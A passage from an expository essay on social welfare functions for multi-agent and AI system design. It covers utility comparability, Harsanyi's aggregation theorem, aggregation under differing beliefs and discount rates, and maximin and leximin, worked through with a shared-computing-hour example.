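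"Comparable units" requires more than knowing whose gain is larger. If A gains more from a change than B loses, and B loses more than C does, we still don't know whether A's gain exceeds the two losses combined. Roberts proved that if the designer has only this kind of ranking of gains and losses for the two options being compared, the only rules that meet Arrow's conditions add up the utilities of two agents and ignore everyone else.

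For the product, we can repeat the argument with multiplication. Suppose the agents' gains over the benchmark are (2, 6) in one outcome and (4, 3) in another, so both products are 12. Dividing A's gains by 2 and B's by 3 gives (1, 2) and (2, 1), which tie by anonymity. Measuring gains requires the utilities of a third outcome, the benchmark, which independence had excluded, so the group's ranking of x and y may now depend on that outcome. In the computing example, the natural benchmark is that neither agent gets any time. Adding 1 to B's utility also adds 1 to its benchmark, so its gain is still 1 − t and the best split is still one half.

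A designer who knows the zero point of each agent's utility does not need the benchmark. Baccelli points out that if all utilities are positive and only the multipliers are arbitrary, the weighted product satisfies full independence. Conversely, the sum loses its special status when a benchmark is available. Shilov, He and colleagues (2025) note in *Invariant Price of Anarchy* that comparable units and a benchmark together allow a family of functions, including the sum, the product and, in the limit, the minimum.

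Full comparison lets the designer use more welfare functions, such as (1 − γ) times the mean plus γ times the minimum, with γ between 0 and 1. For the hour of computing time, increasing A's share t beyond 0.2 raises the mean 1.5 times as fast as it lowers the minimum. Maximizing the function therefore gives A the whole hour when γ is below 0.6, but only a fifth of it when γ is above 0.6.

Even when utilities can be compared, the choice of welfare function is more limited than it looks. Roberts shows that if (10, 10) is exactly as good as (8, 14), it must also be exactly as good as (6, 18), so a designer cannot become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. If the function mixes the mean and the minimum, how well off an agent is can also settle a dispute in which it has no stake. Suppose A and B disagree about two options that are equally good for C. If C is the worst off in both, the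 minimum is the same and the choice depends on the mean alone, but if C is well off, the minimum matters too. Blackorby and Bossert report that if we rule this out for three or more agents, and also require anonymity, a stronger Pareto condition and a very weak equity condition, only leximin and the sum remain (though ties in the sum may be broken either way).

Nebel doubts that such invariance conditions are as harmless as the example of miles and kilometres suggests. Suppose a designer gives extra weight to agents whose well-being is below 50. Then (45, 45) is better than (60, 30), but if everyone's life became twice as good, (90, 90) and (120, 60) would tie because everyone would be above the threshold. The conditions rule out this change in ranking because doubling all the numbers looks like a change of unit. But a real change of unit would also double the threshold to 100, so the ranking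 would stay the same. The theorems therefore exclude some welfare functions that do not depend on an arbitrary choice of unit.

### Roads and water

Shilov and colleagues apply the levels of comparability to a road network with 80 commuters. Forty live far away and have already driven one stretch of road when they meet the other forty. From there, everyone takes either a fast or a slow road to the same destination. If only units of delay are comparable, the designer minimises the total delay, and it doesn't matter who gets the fast road. With full comparability, the designer can also count the earlier delay and compensate the long-distance commuters with more use of the fast road.

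The designer could also refuse to compare the two groups, arguing that people who live far away chose a bigger house over a shorter commute. The designer would then maximize the product of everyone's savings relative to uncontrolled traffic, and each commuter would use the fast road half the time.

Percentage comparisons may be unreliable even when the ranking is sound. If welfare is the sum of utilities, giving A the whole computing hour scores 4 and an even split scores 2.5, so the first is 60% better. If we add 1 to B's utility in both cases, the scores become 5 and 3.5, and the advantage falls to 43%. Shilov, He and colleagues describe the same problem on roads. If all drivers must use one access road before choosing a route, a longer delay there makes their choices look closer to the best possible in percentage terms, even though the choices haven't changed.

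In the water example, farmers share a fixed supply, and the regulator cannot tell how much each crop benefits from it. Suppose farmer i holds water rights cᵢ and gets a benefit qᵢxᵢ from an amount xᵢ, with no water as the benchmark. The regulator maximises the product of (qᵢxᵢ)^cᵢ. The unknown qᵢ only multiply this product by a constant, so they do not affect the best allocation, which is to divide the water in proportion to the rights. For example, two farmers with rights of 3 and 1 would get 75 and 25 of 100 units. This holds even if the second benefits ten times as much from each unit, in which case maximising the weighted sum would give the second farmer all the water.

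Many irrigation authorities already divide water in proportion to rights, and the derivation gives them a reason to do so without measuring anyone's benefit. But it assumes that benefits keep rising in proportion to water. If the second farmer's crop could use only 10 units, the rule would waste 15. The rights come from law or custom, and the theorem does not show that they are fair.

### Where comparability could come from

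Money is the most familiar common unit. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, call utilities comparable when each added unit of something raises everyone's utility by the same number. Money does this if each agent's utility equals its dollars plus a separate term for everything else. If A would pay $4 for the whole hour and B would pay $1, we can write their utilities as 4t and 1 − t. We then can't multiply B's utility by 10 without doing the same to A's.

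The obvious objection is that A may be willing to pay more only because its owner is richer. Caradonna and Raines do not claim that equal numbers mean equal satisfaction, and they show that the same preferences can have several common units, which generally lead to different group rankings. They also criticise the common shortcut of measuring each household's welfare by the income it would need at reference prices to be equally well off, then adding up the results. In their example of two tax reforms that raise the same revenue, this sum favours one reform and the sum of comparable utilities favours the other.

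Time seems fairer, since everyone has 24 hours in a day. If the scheduler counts only machine time, A scores t and B scores 1 − t, so every split has the same sum, while the minimum and the product are both highest when the split is even. But this treats the hour as equally valuable to both agents, whatever they do with it. A ten-minute delay matters more to a surgeon on the way to an operation than to somebody out for a drive.

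A designer can also normalise each agent's range by setting its worst option to 0 and its best to 1. This cancels any arbitrary multiplier and constant, so it requires no prior comparison between agents. For the hour, it again gives t and 1 − t. Baccelli explains that this method violates independence. Suppose the scheduler adds an option in which B gets an hour on a faster machine, worth 2 to B, and A gets nothing. B's normalised utility for the original splits falls to (1 − t)/2, so among those splits the sum is now highest when A gets the whole hour, even though neither agent values them differently than before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises a moral objection. Someone content with cheap food and someone satisfied only by caviar would both score 1 when they get what they want, which may be unfair to the person with modest tastes.

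The last possibility is to decide politically what to compare. Shilov and colleagues note that when solar generators produce more power than the grid can carry, equal treatment could mean cutting everyone's output by the same amount or the same fraction, or letting everyone export the same amount. They expect people to find it easier to settle such questions than to judge a finished policy. This seems plausible, but deciding comparability politically weakens the theorems as a justification, because a designer who already wants to add up utilities can declare that their units are comparable.

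Rough comparisons may be enough. Roberts recalls Sen's remark that Nero's gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined loss of the other Romans, which we can accept without an exact scale. Suppose one unit of B's utility is worth k units of A's. The sum is then 4t + k(1 − t), and A should get the whole hour as long as k is below 4. A designer who is confident that k is below 4 doesn't need its exact value.

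Rewards in machine learning usually have arbitrary scales. A programmer can give an agent 1 point or 100 for reaching its goal, and multiplying all its rewards by the same positive number does not change which behaviour is best for it. If separate teams build A and B, the sum of the two rewards depends partly on the scale each team chose. One team could shift the whole computing hour to its own agent by multiplying its rewards by 10. A team that writes both reward functions can prevent this by giving a point the same meaning in each, such as one dollar saved.

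## Adding utilities: the utilitarian sum and Harsanyi's theorem

The simplest welfare function adds up the agents' utilities. The plain sum, u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, counts every agent equally. The weighted sum, w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, multiplies each utility by a weight, so an agent with weight 2 counts twice as much as one with weight 1. Sometimes the total has an obvious meaning. For example, if a clinic divides a scarce drug and each patient's utility is their chance of recovery, the sum is the expected number of patients who recover.

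The plain sum gives A the whole hour of computing time, so the payoffs are (4, 0). If the sum is weighted, the whole hour moves to B once B's weight is more than four times A's. Weights don't produce a compromise because each agent's last minute is worth as much to it as the first. With diminishing returns the sum divides the hour, but it still doesn't depend on how utility is distributed, so (4, 0) and (2, 2) would count as equally good.

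Many people find (4, 0) hard to accept. The best-known argument for adding utilities anyway comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who in 1955 derived the sum from premises about risk, without assuming that utilities should be added.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

A lottery is an option that leads to various outcomes with known probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences over lotteries meet a few conditions behaves as if it maximises expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. The agent must be able to compare any two lotteries, and its preferences must be transitive. Mixing the same chance of a third lottery into both options must not change which one it prefers. A continuity condition rules out outcomes so good or bad that any chance of them, however small, outweighs everything else. If A's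 utility in this sense is 4t, A is indifferent between half an hour for certain and a coin toss for the whole hour.

Harsanyi's theorem has three premises:

1. Every agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
2. The group's preferences satisfy them too.
3. Whenever all agents are indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. (This is Pareto indifference.)

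It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, plus a constant.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, derive this by dividing fruit between two people. The same steps work for the hour of computing time if the scheduler can leave part of it idle. Write W for the group's utility, and set it to 0 when the whole hour is idle. Now compare two coin tosses:

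| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **First toss** | even split: (2, ½) | all idle: (0, 0) |
| **Second toss** | A gets half an hour, the rest is idle: (2, 0) | B gets half an hour, the rest is idle: (0, ½) |

A expects 1 from either toss and B expects ¼ from either, so both are indifferent. The group is therefore indifferent too, by the third premise. Since the group maximises expected utility, ½W(2, ½) = ½W(2, 0) + ½W(0, ½). Doubling both sides gives W(2, ½) = W(2, 0) + W(0, ½), so the value of the even split is the sum of a part due to A and a part due to B.

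Each part is also proportional to that agent's utility. A is indifferent between half an hour and a coin toss for the whole hour, and if B gets nothing either way, B is indifferent too. The group must therefore be indifferent, so W(2, 0) is half of W(4, 0). The same reasoning works for other shares and for B. With w_A = W(4, 0)/4 and w_B = W(0, 1), a split that gives A a share t of the hour is worth 4t·w_A + (1 − t)·w_B, so the even split is worth 2w_A + ½w_B.

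The result depends heavily on the second premise. In the first toss, A and B either both get something or both get nothing, while in the second exactly one of them gets something. A group that maximises expected utility and defers to the agents' indifference must be indifferent between the two tosses.

The derivation also assumes that we can combine any result for A with any result for B, an assumption Harsanyi stated explicitly only in 1992. The theorem holds without it, but the weights may then not be unique. For example, if A and B had identical utilities in every outcome, weights of 1 and 1 would give the same ranking as weights of 2 and 0.

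Pareto indifference allows zero or negative weights. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, prefers it for this reason, since a group might want to oppose a sociopath's wishes when nobody else has a stake. Every weight becomes positive if we also require the group to prefer any lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small violations of the Pareto condition still leave the group's utility close to a weighted sum.

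### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not determine the weights. If we multiply B's utility by 10, we can divide B's weight by 10 and keep the same ranking. Two designers could accept every premise and still disagree about whether A or B should get the hour.

Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with Sen's result that only dictatorships are possible when utilities can't be compared between agents. Sen's result applies to rules that cover every possible list of utilities, while Harsanyi's premises concern a single list, so his weights can change whenever the utilities do. Sen objected that a formula with such weights is not really utilitarian. Mongin (1994) answered by extending the theorem to rules that cover many lists. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2018), the weights stay fixed, and they are equal if swapping the agents' utilities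 makes no difference to the group. But treating a utility of 4 for A and a utility of 4 for B as interchangeable already assumes a common unit.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, get equal weights by rescaling each agent's utility to run from 0 to 1. They give separate axioms for two versions, one that rescales over the options now available and one that rescales over all conceivable options. The two versions give opposite results in an example the paper takes from the economist David Pearce. Four children can have 1,001 toys each while a fifth dies of an illness, or 1,000 toys each while the fifth is cured. If these are the only two options on the scale, each child's preference counts as 1, and the sum favors the extra toys by four to one. If the scale also includes options in which each of the other children dies, one extra toy counts for almost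 nothing, and the sum favors the cure. The second version is clearly better here, but it requires someone to decide what is conceivable.

It is also questionable whether the utilities measure how much an agent benefits. Suppose an agent prefers a coin toss between $1,000 and nothing to $500 for certain. Its utility must then rise more from $500 to $1,000 than from $0 to $500. This difference reflects only the agent's preference for the gamble, so it doesn't show that the second $500 would benefit the agent more than the first. Sen pressed this objection from the 1970s on, and a 1991 survey by John Weymark persuaded many economists of it.

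Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an example in which utility is the square root of well-being. If two people each have 5 units of well-being, their total utility is about 4.5. If one has 10 units and the other has none, total well-being is the same, but total utility is only about 3.2. Adding up these utilities therefore gives priority to people who are badly off, which a classical utilitarian would reject.

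One could close the gap by assuming that each person is best off maximising their own expected well-being. Gambling all of one's well-being on a double-or-nothing coin toss would then be just as good as keeping it, which the philosopher John Broome considered implausible at first sight. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, point out that Sen's objection shows only that the utilities might not measure welfare.

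Even without settling this, the theorem links aversion to inequality with aversion to risk, which seem unrelated. If we treat everyone alike, the group has to be exactly as averse to inequality in well-being as each person should be to risk in their own. Someone who favors strong aversion to inequality but no aversion to risk in well-being has to reject a premise.

### The impartial observer

Harsanyi's separate argument, first sketched in 1953, does give equal weights. He imagined an observer who has an equal chance of becoming each member of the group, with that member's tastes as well as circumstances. The observer maximises expected utility and, when imagining life as a particular member, ranks options as that member would. Harsanyi took whatever the observer prefers to be best for the group.

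With two agents sharing the hour, the observer's expected utility is ½ × 4t + ½ × (1 − t) = ½ + 1.5t. This increases with t, so the observer gives A the whole hour, accepting an even chance of becoming B and getting nothing. In general, the observer maximises average utility, which gives the same ranking as the sum when the number of agents is fixed.

This argument needs stronger assumptions than the aggregation theorem, whose premises Harsanyi described as "almost trivial". To use the numbers 4 and 1, the observer must already be able to compare an hour as A with an hour as B. Mongin and Pivato doubt that anyone has enough empathy for this, since we might imagine some of what it was like to be Cleopatra but surely not all. An observer who gives up every personal taste may also have no standpoint from which to judge.

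The assumption of equal chances is also open to question. If ignorance doesn't require equal probabilities, different observers can choose different ones, which produce different weights. The philosopher John Rawls rejected any use of probabilities here and reached a rule that favours the worst-off.

### A coin toss for one indivisible good

Both arguments require the group to maximise expected utility. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond gave a simple case against this. Suppose the hour is now indivisible and worth 1 to whichever agent gets it. The scheduler can give it to A or toss a coin for it:

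| | Heads | Tails | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Give it to A** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Toss a coin** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | ½, ½ |

The total is 1 in every case, so the sum ranks the two options equally. Many people would toss the coin because it gives B a "fair shake", in Diamond's words. But if the group is indifferent between A having the hour and B having it, then under expected utility theory it must also be indifferent between either outcome and any lottery over them. A parent who has one present for two children and strictly prefers to draw lots breaks the same rule.

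Harsanyi replied that a group should meet ordinary standards of rationality. Sen answered that this assumes what is in dispute, since the example is meant to test those standards. Harsanyi's better reply was that a lottery has already taken place. Before A and B knew who they would be, each had the same chance of being the one who gets the hour, so a second lottery adds nothing. But this argument would equally justify a scheduler that gave A the hour every day for a year. Simon Grant and colleagues argued in 2010 that we may treat lotteries over who someone is differently from lotteries over what they get.

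The coin makes the agents' chances equal, but somebody still ends up with nothing. Economists call concern for equal chances ex ante egalitarianism and concern for equal results ex post egalitarianism, and the two can lead to opposite choices. Mongin and Pivato take an example from Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico in which the total is always 4. One policy gives A 3 and B 1 for certain, while another gives 4 to the winner of a coin toss and 0 to the loser. The second has more equal chances, since each agent expects 2, but the first always has more equal results.

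A designer who judges gambles by their results can even override a unanimous preference. Suppose one gamble gives two agents utilities of 81 and 9, another gives them 64 and 25, and a fair coin decides who gets the larger amount. Each agent expects 45 from the first gamble and 44.5 from the second, so both prefer the first. A designer who adds the square roots of the final utilities gets 9 + 3 = 12 for the first and 8 + 5 = 13 for the second, and so chooses the second. Adler and Sanchirico nevertheless favour judging by results, which typically means spending more to prevent disasters that would hit a few people very hard.

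Some rules account for both concerns. Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed calculating several weighted averages of each option's utilities, taken over agents and coin results, and using the lowest as the option's score. With suitable weights, this gives 0.5 to guaranteeing each agent half, 0.4 to Diamond's coin toss and 0.3 to giving A the good outright. That ordering seems right, but the weights have no obvious interpretation, so a designer would mostly choose them to get the answers they wanted.

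### When agents disagree about facts

Harsanyi's lotteries come with probabilities that everyone accepts, but agents often disagree about how likely things are. Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and B thinks there is a 40% chance. They consider a deal in which A gains 20 and B loses 25 if it rains, and the reverse happens if it stays dry. Each expects to gain 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 25 = 2, so both want the deal. Yet it lowers their total utility by 5 whatever the weather. A group that adds their utilities with equal weights has to reject it, however likely it thinks rain is. (Mongin and Pivato use a similar example in which the loser loses only 10, so the total rises.)

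Unequal weights might rescue this deal, but they don't solve the general problem. Philippe Mongin considered two agents and a group that each maximise expected utility using their own probabilities, where the group follows the agents whenever they agree. He proved in 1995 that the agents must then have either the same utilities (apart from scale) or the same probabilities, assuming they rank at least one pair of options the same way. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser had reached a similar impossibility from other axioms in 1979.

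To see why, suppose the group gives equal weight to the agents' expected utilities, each calculated from that agent's own beliefs. If it rains, A's utility enters the total multiplied by 0.6 and B's by 0.4. If it stays dry, the multipliers are 0.4 and 0.6. The group would therefore give A's gains more weight relative to B's in the rain than in dry weather. But a group that maximises expected utility uses the same utility function for outcomes in both cases, so it has to trade off A's gains against B's at the same rate.

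Weakening expected utility theory doesn't help much. Mongin and Pivato report that the impossibility remains even if the group only has to prefer an option that is better in every state of the world. In the example, refusing the deal gives a higher total in both rain and sun.

A more promising response is to question the agreement between A and B. Both want the deal only because each expects the other to lose, which Mongin called spurious unanimity. A duel between two overconfident men is another example. A designer has good reason to respect what agents want, but less reason to respect their forecasts, because evidence can show those to be wrong.

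Gilboa, Dov Samet and Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that the group should follow unanimous preferences only when the options depend on events whose probabilities all agents agree on. The group's utility for outcomes is then a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs.

This rule still goes wrong when agents have private information. Suppose there are three possible states, with probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49%. Agent A learns that the third is false, and agent B learns that the first is false. Together they know that the second is true, but each alone gives it only about a 4% chance. If an option pays both of them 100 in the first and third states and nothing in the second, each thinks it has about a 96% chance of paying. The rule therefore selects it, even though their combined evidence shows that it will pay nothing. The agents need to share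 their evidence before the group averages their beliefs.

### Weights that follow the better predictor

One could instead keep following the agents' unanimous preferences, even when they rest on different beliefs, and let the weights vary. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) worked out what this means for a machine that acts for several owners over time, such as a couple's domestic robot or an AI system that two nations share instead of racing to build rival ones.

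In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

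Critch and Russell (2017) show in *Servant of Many Masters* that no fixed weights produce this policy. If Alice's share of the weight is below one third, the robot always gives the whole cake to Bob. Between one third and two thirds it always splits the cake, and above two thirds it always gives the whole cake to Alice. At the borderline values the robot is indifferent between two divisions, but it still cannot give both Alice and Bob 27.

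Critch proved that an efficient policy multiplies each owner's initial weight by the probability that owner assigned to what the machine has observed. A policy is efficient if no other policy would improve one owner's prospects, as that owner sees them, without worsening the other's. If Alice and Bob start with weights of ½ each and the cake looks red, the new weights are ½ × 0.9 = 0.45 and ½ × 0.1 = 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, against 20 for a split and 3 for giving it all to Bob. A second, independent observation to which they assigned the same probabilities would raise the ratio of their weights from 9:1 to 81:1. If the owners have the same beliefs, the multipliers are equal and the relative weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

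The calculation resembles how a scientist updates beliefs on new evidence, but here a good forecast also gives Alice more influence over the robot's goals. The bet is also a case of spurious unanimity, since Alice and Bob both expect to gain from it only because their forecasts are incompatible. Whatever colour the cake looks, giving it all to one person produces a total utility of 30, whereas splitting it produces 40.

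I would not stop two informed owners from making such a bet, but a public regulator has less reason to make one on citizens' behalf.

 Critch's result also assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which sets aside the problem of private information.

A robot that serves only Alice is also efficient, so the owners still have to bargain over the initial weights. Each may gain by misstating their beliefs, and Bob has a strong incentive to back out once the cake looks red.

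### Different discount rates

Agents can also disagree about how much the future matters. An agent with a discount factor of ⅔ values a payoff next year at two thirds of the same payoff now. Mongin and Pivato note that Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved a version of the impossibility theorem with discount rates in place of probabilities. The resulting problem is time inconsistency, where a group makes a plan and later wants to abandon it even though nothing unexpected has happened.

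An example from Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, shows how this happens. Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it at a one-off cost of $1 million each, after which each earns $6 million a year. Alice's discount factor is ⅔ and Bob's is ⅓. Their discounted payoffs, in millions, depend on when they invest:

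| Invest | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Now** | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| **After 1 year** | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| **After 2 years** | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| **After 3 years** | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| **Never** | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice would invest at once and Bob never would, but the total is highest if they wait two years. After a year the hotel is unchanged, so if they redo the calculation, they get the same table, and waiting two more years again gives the highest total. If they recalculate every year, they never invest, and get 13.5 instead of 14.11.

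To carry out the original plan, their manager has to keep discounting from the starting date. After two years, Alice's payoffs are multiplied by (⅔)² = 4/9 and Bob's by (⅓)² = 1/9, so Alice counts four times as much as Bob and investing is now best. The weights shift towards the more patient owner, much as Critch's weights shift towards the better predictor. Bob could fairly object that Alice's extra weight does not come from better predictions.

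A manager that ignores the date does worse. Its best policy without randomising is never to invest, but investing with probability one quarter each year raises the expected total to about 13.67. (Bahmani and colleagues give one quarter as the probability of not investing, but their total matches a one-quarter probability of investing.) Pitis derived a related result from axioms, showing that no reward function that depends only on the current situation and action can represent a consistent combination of objectives with different discount rates.

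Bahmani and colleagues proved that some best strategy never randomises and depends only on the current situation and the number of steps taken. After enough steps, it does what is best for the most patient owner and uses the others' interests only to break ties. If no two discount factors are extremely close together, an algorithm can find such a strategy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

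Restricting the manager to strategies that ignore the date makes the computation harder. Deciding whether any such strategy reaches a given total is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The problem is NP-hard even with two owners who always receive identical rewards and differ only in their patience.

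## Putting the worst-off first: maximin and leximin

Maximizing the sum of utilities gives A the whole hour of computing time and B nothing. Maximin ranks outcomes only by the utility of whichever agent is worst off, so it avoids this result. It selects t = 0.2, which gives A 12 minutes, B 48 minutes, and both a utility of 0.8. Total utility is 1.6, compared with 4 when A has the whole hour.

Leximin adds a tie-breaking rule to maximin. Bosmans and Ooghe (2013) give the standard definition in *A characterization of maximin*. Leximin sorts each outcome's utilities from lowest to highest and compares the lowest ones. If they are equal, it compares the second lowest, and so on until two numbers differ. The outcome with the larger number is better, and if no numbers differ, the outcomes tie.

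| Two outcomes for three agents | Maximin | Leximin |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 3, 3) and (1, 9, 9) | first is better | first is better |
| (1, 5, 5) and (1, 2, 3) | tie | first is better |
| (1, 3, 3) and (1, 2, 9) | tie | first is better |
| (1, 4, 9) and (9, 1, 4) | tie | tie |

In the second row, two of the three agents are better off in the first outcome and nobody is worse off, but maximin still ranks the two outcomes equally.

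The same thing can happen with the hour. Suppose a third agent, C, has a job on another machine and gets 0.5 however A and B split their time. Every split with t between 0.125 and 0.5 then has a minimum payoff of 0.5, so maximin ranks them all equally, along with some allocations that leave part of the hour idle. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the payoffs of A and B, and again selects t = 0.2.

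### The axioms behind leximin

The economist Peter Hammond proved in 1976 that leximin is the only ranking that meets three conditions:

1. Anonymity: swapping the agents' names makes no difference.
2. Strong Pareto: an outcome that is better for someone and worse for nobody ranks higher.
3. Hammond equity: if a change affects only two agents, and the worse-off one gains while the better-off one loses but stays ahead, the new outcome is at least as good as the old one.

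The third condition doesn't limit how much the better-off agent loses. The older Pigou–Dalton transfer principle, as *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026) defines it, requires one agent's loss to equal the other's gain, and the new outcome is then strictly better. Moving from (2, 8) to (4, 6) satisfies the conditions of both principles. Moving from (2, 8) to (3, 4) takes 4 from one agent to give the other 1. Hammond equity also supports this change, but Pigou–Dalton doesn't apply. A designer who adds the square roots of utilities can accept Pigou–Dalton and still reject the second change, which lowers the score from about 4.24 to 3.73.

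Maximin fails this strict version of Pigou–Dalton. It ranks (1, 2, 8) and (1, 4, 6) equally because the transfer doesn't reach the worst-off agent.

Bosmans and Ooghe report Hammond's argument that his condition looks extreme only if we can compare the sizes of gains and losses. If we can compare only levels, it is meaningless to say that one agent lost four times what the other gained. Pigou–Dalton, which requires the gain to equal the loss, is then meaningless too. *Hammond’s Equity Principle and the Measurement of Ordinal Inequalities* therefore replaces Pigou–Dalton transfers with Hammond's when measuring inequality in things we can only rank.

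The conditions give the worst-off agent absolute priority, as an example starting from (1, 9, 9) shows. By Hammond equity, (1.4, 2.5, 9) is at least as good, since the first agent gains and the second loses. (1.8, 2.5, 2.5) is at least as good as that, since the first agent gains again and the third loses. Everyone is better off at (2, 3, 3) than at (1.8, 2.5, 2.5), so by the Pareto condition (2, 3, 3) is better than (1.8, 2.5, 2.5), and therefore better than (1, 9, 9). The same argument would work if each 9 were a million. Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, proved more generally that if a group settles every conflict between two people by leximin, and meets unrestricted domain and independence, it must use leximin for everything.

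Hammond equity can increase inequality, even though disliking inequality is one possible reason to give priority to the worse-off. It ranks (11, 12, 1000, 1000) at least as high as (10, 100, 1000, 1000). But the Gini index, a common measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same, is about 0.49 for the former and 0.46 for the latter, because the second agent is further behind the top two. Bosmans and Ooghe give a similar example and propose a milder condition that applies only when one agent is worst off and all the others are equally well off, so that narrowing the gap clearly reduces inequality.

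They prove that the milder condition, together with anonymity, continuity and a Pareto condition that applies only when everyone gains, still leads to maximin. Continuity means that tiny changes in utilities never reverse a strict ranking. In the example above, the milder condition allows us to go from (1, 9, 9) to (1.8, 2.5, 2.5) in one step.

Leximin also satisfies separability, which requires that agents with no stake in a choice not affect it. Endriss (2010) points out in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* that maximin violates separability. If A and B can have (3, 9) or (4, 5), maximin ranks the second higher when C has 10 either way, but ranks the two equally when C has 1 either way.

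Hammond's proof does not need separability, but d'Aspremont and Gevers used separability to reach leximin without assuming Hammond equity. As noted earlier, comparing only utility levels could justify favouring the better-off just as well as the worse-off. But if we also require separability, anonymity, strong Pareto and independence, and rule out leximax, which gives priority to the best-off, only leximin is left. A designer who wants a compromise therefore needs to know more than who is worse off than whom.

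### Rawls's original position

The best-known philosophical argument for putting the worst-off first comes from *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999; first published in 1971). Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society from an "original position", in which they do not know their own talents, social position or aims. They know only that they will want all-purpose goods such as liberties, opportunities and income.

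The argument starts from an equal division, since nobody in this position can expect more than an equal share or has reason to accept less. But some inequalities benefit everyone, for example when the prospect of high earnings leads people to start businesses that raise workers' wages. The choosers have no reason to refuse such inequalities, as long as the people who gain least agree. This leads to Rawls's difference principle, which allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Equal liberties and fair equality of opportunity take priority over it.

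Rawls also compared the choice to the maximin rule for decisions under uncertainty, which selects the option whose worst result is best. He agreed that this is usually a poor rule, but thought it reasonable when someone has no basis for estimating probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the rule guarantees, and might find the worst results of the alternatives intolerable. He argued that the original position has all these features. The agreement made there is also permanent, and he doubted that people could honestly promise to put up with a loss of freedom so that others could gain.

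In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls called the principle of fairness and the rule for uncertain choices "two very different things", and set out to defend the principle without relying on the rule. The maximin welfare function also differs from his principle because it compares utilities, whereas his principle compares people's shares of all-purpose goods.

### Harsanyi's reply

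Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued against using the maximin rule for choices under uncertainty. Suppose you live in New York and must choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago, but you would have to fly there to take it. The worst result of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so the maximin rule requires you to stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is, and for the same reason it would prevent you from ever crossing a street.

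Harsanyi argued that people in the original position should instead reason like his impartial observer, who has an equal chance of being anyone and so prefers the highest average utility. For the computing hour, the highest average is 2, while maximin guarantees only 0.8. Ordinary caution can't justify choosing the 0.8, because utilities of this kind already reflect how an agent feels about risk.

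He also argued that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose I offer you either $100 if a candidate wins or $100 if she loses. Your choice shows which result you treat as at least as likely. On his account, anyone who follows maximin acts as if the worst result were almost certain.

That last claim is too simple, because which agent is worse off depends on the split. A is worse off when t is below 0.2, and B is worse off when it is above. If you had a 20% chance of being A, every split would have an expected utility of 0.8. With any other probability, giving one agent the whole hour would be best. No single probability makes t = 0.2 the only best choice, so a maximin chooser isn't just being pessimistic about the odds. Harsanyi's better argument is that anyone who meets certain standards of rationality must act as if they had consistent probabilities.

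Rawls's book already contained two objections to reasoning from equal chances. The first is that people in the original position have no evidence that their chances are equal. He wrote that assuming equal chances is "an indirect way of stipulating" the principle of average utility. Harsanyi partly accepted this, since he allowed that equal chances might simply express the moral principle that everyone's interests count equally.

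Rawls's second objection is that the average combines utilities that depend on different people's aims. A devout person does not regard becoming a contented atheist as just another way of being satisfied. Rawls assumed that people in the original position have deep interests of this kind and want to protect them, even though they don't know what those interests are.

Moehler (2018) concludes in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that Rawls and Harsanyi were expressing different moral ideals, and that neither made a technical mistake about decisions. This seems right, because what the choosers will choose depends largely on whether we let them use equal probabilities, and decision theory alone doesn't tell us whether to let them.

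A designer may have better evidence about the odds than people in the original position. Rawls discussed an argument from the economist Francis Edgeworth that maximising total utility every time will benefit everyone in the long run. He objected that this requires many small, independent decisions and people who move randomly between social positions, conditions that real societies don't meet. A computer scheduler might meet them. If two owners are randomly assigned the roles of A and B each day for 100 days, each can expect a total of about 200 from maximising the sum, compared with 80 from maximin. If the roles never change, B's owner gets nothing when the sum is maximised.

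### Hard cases

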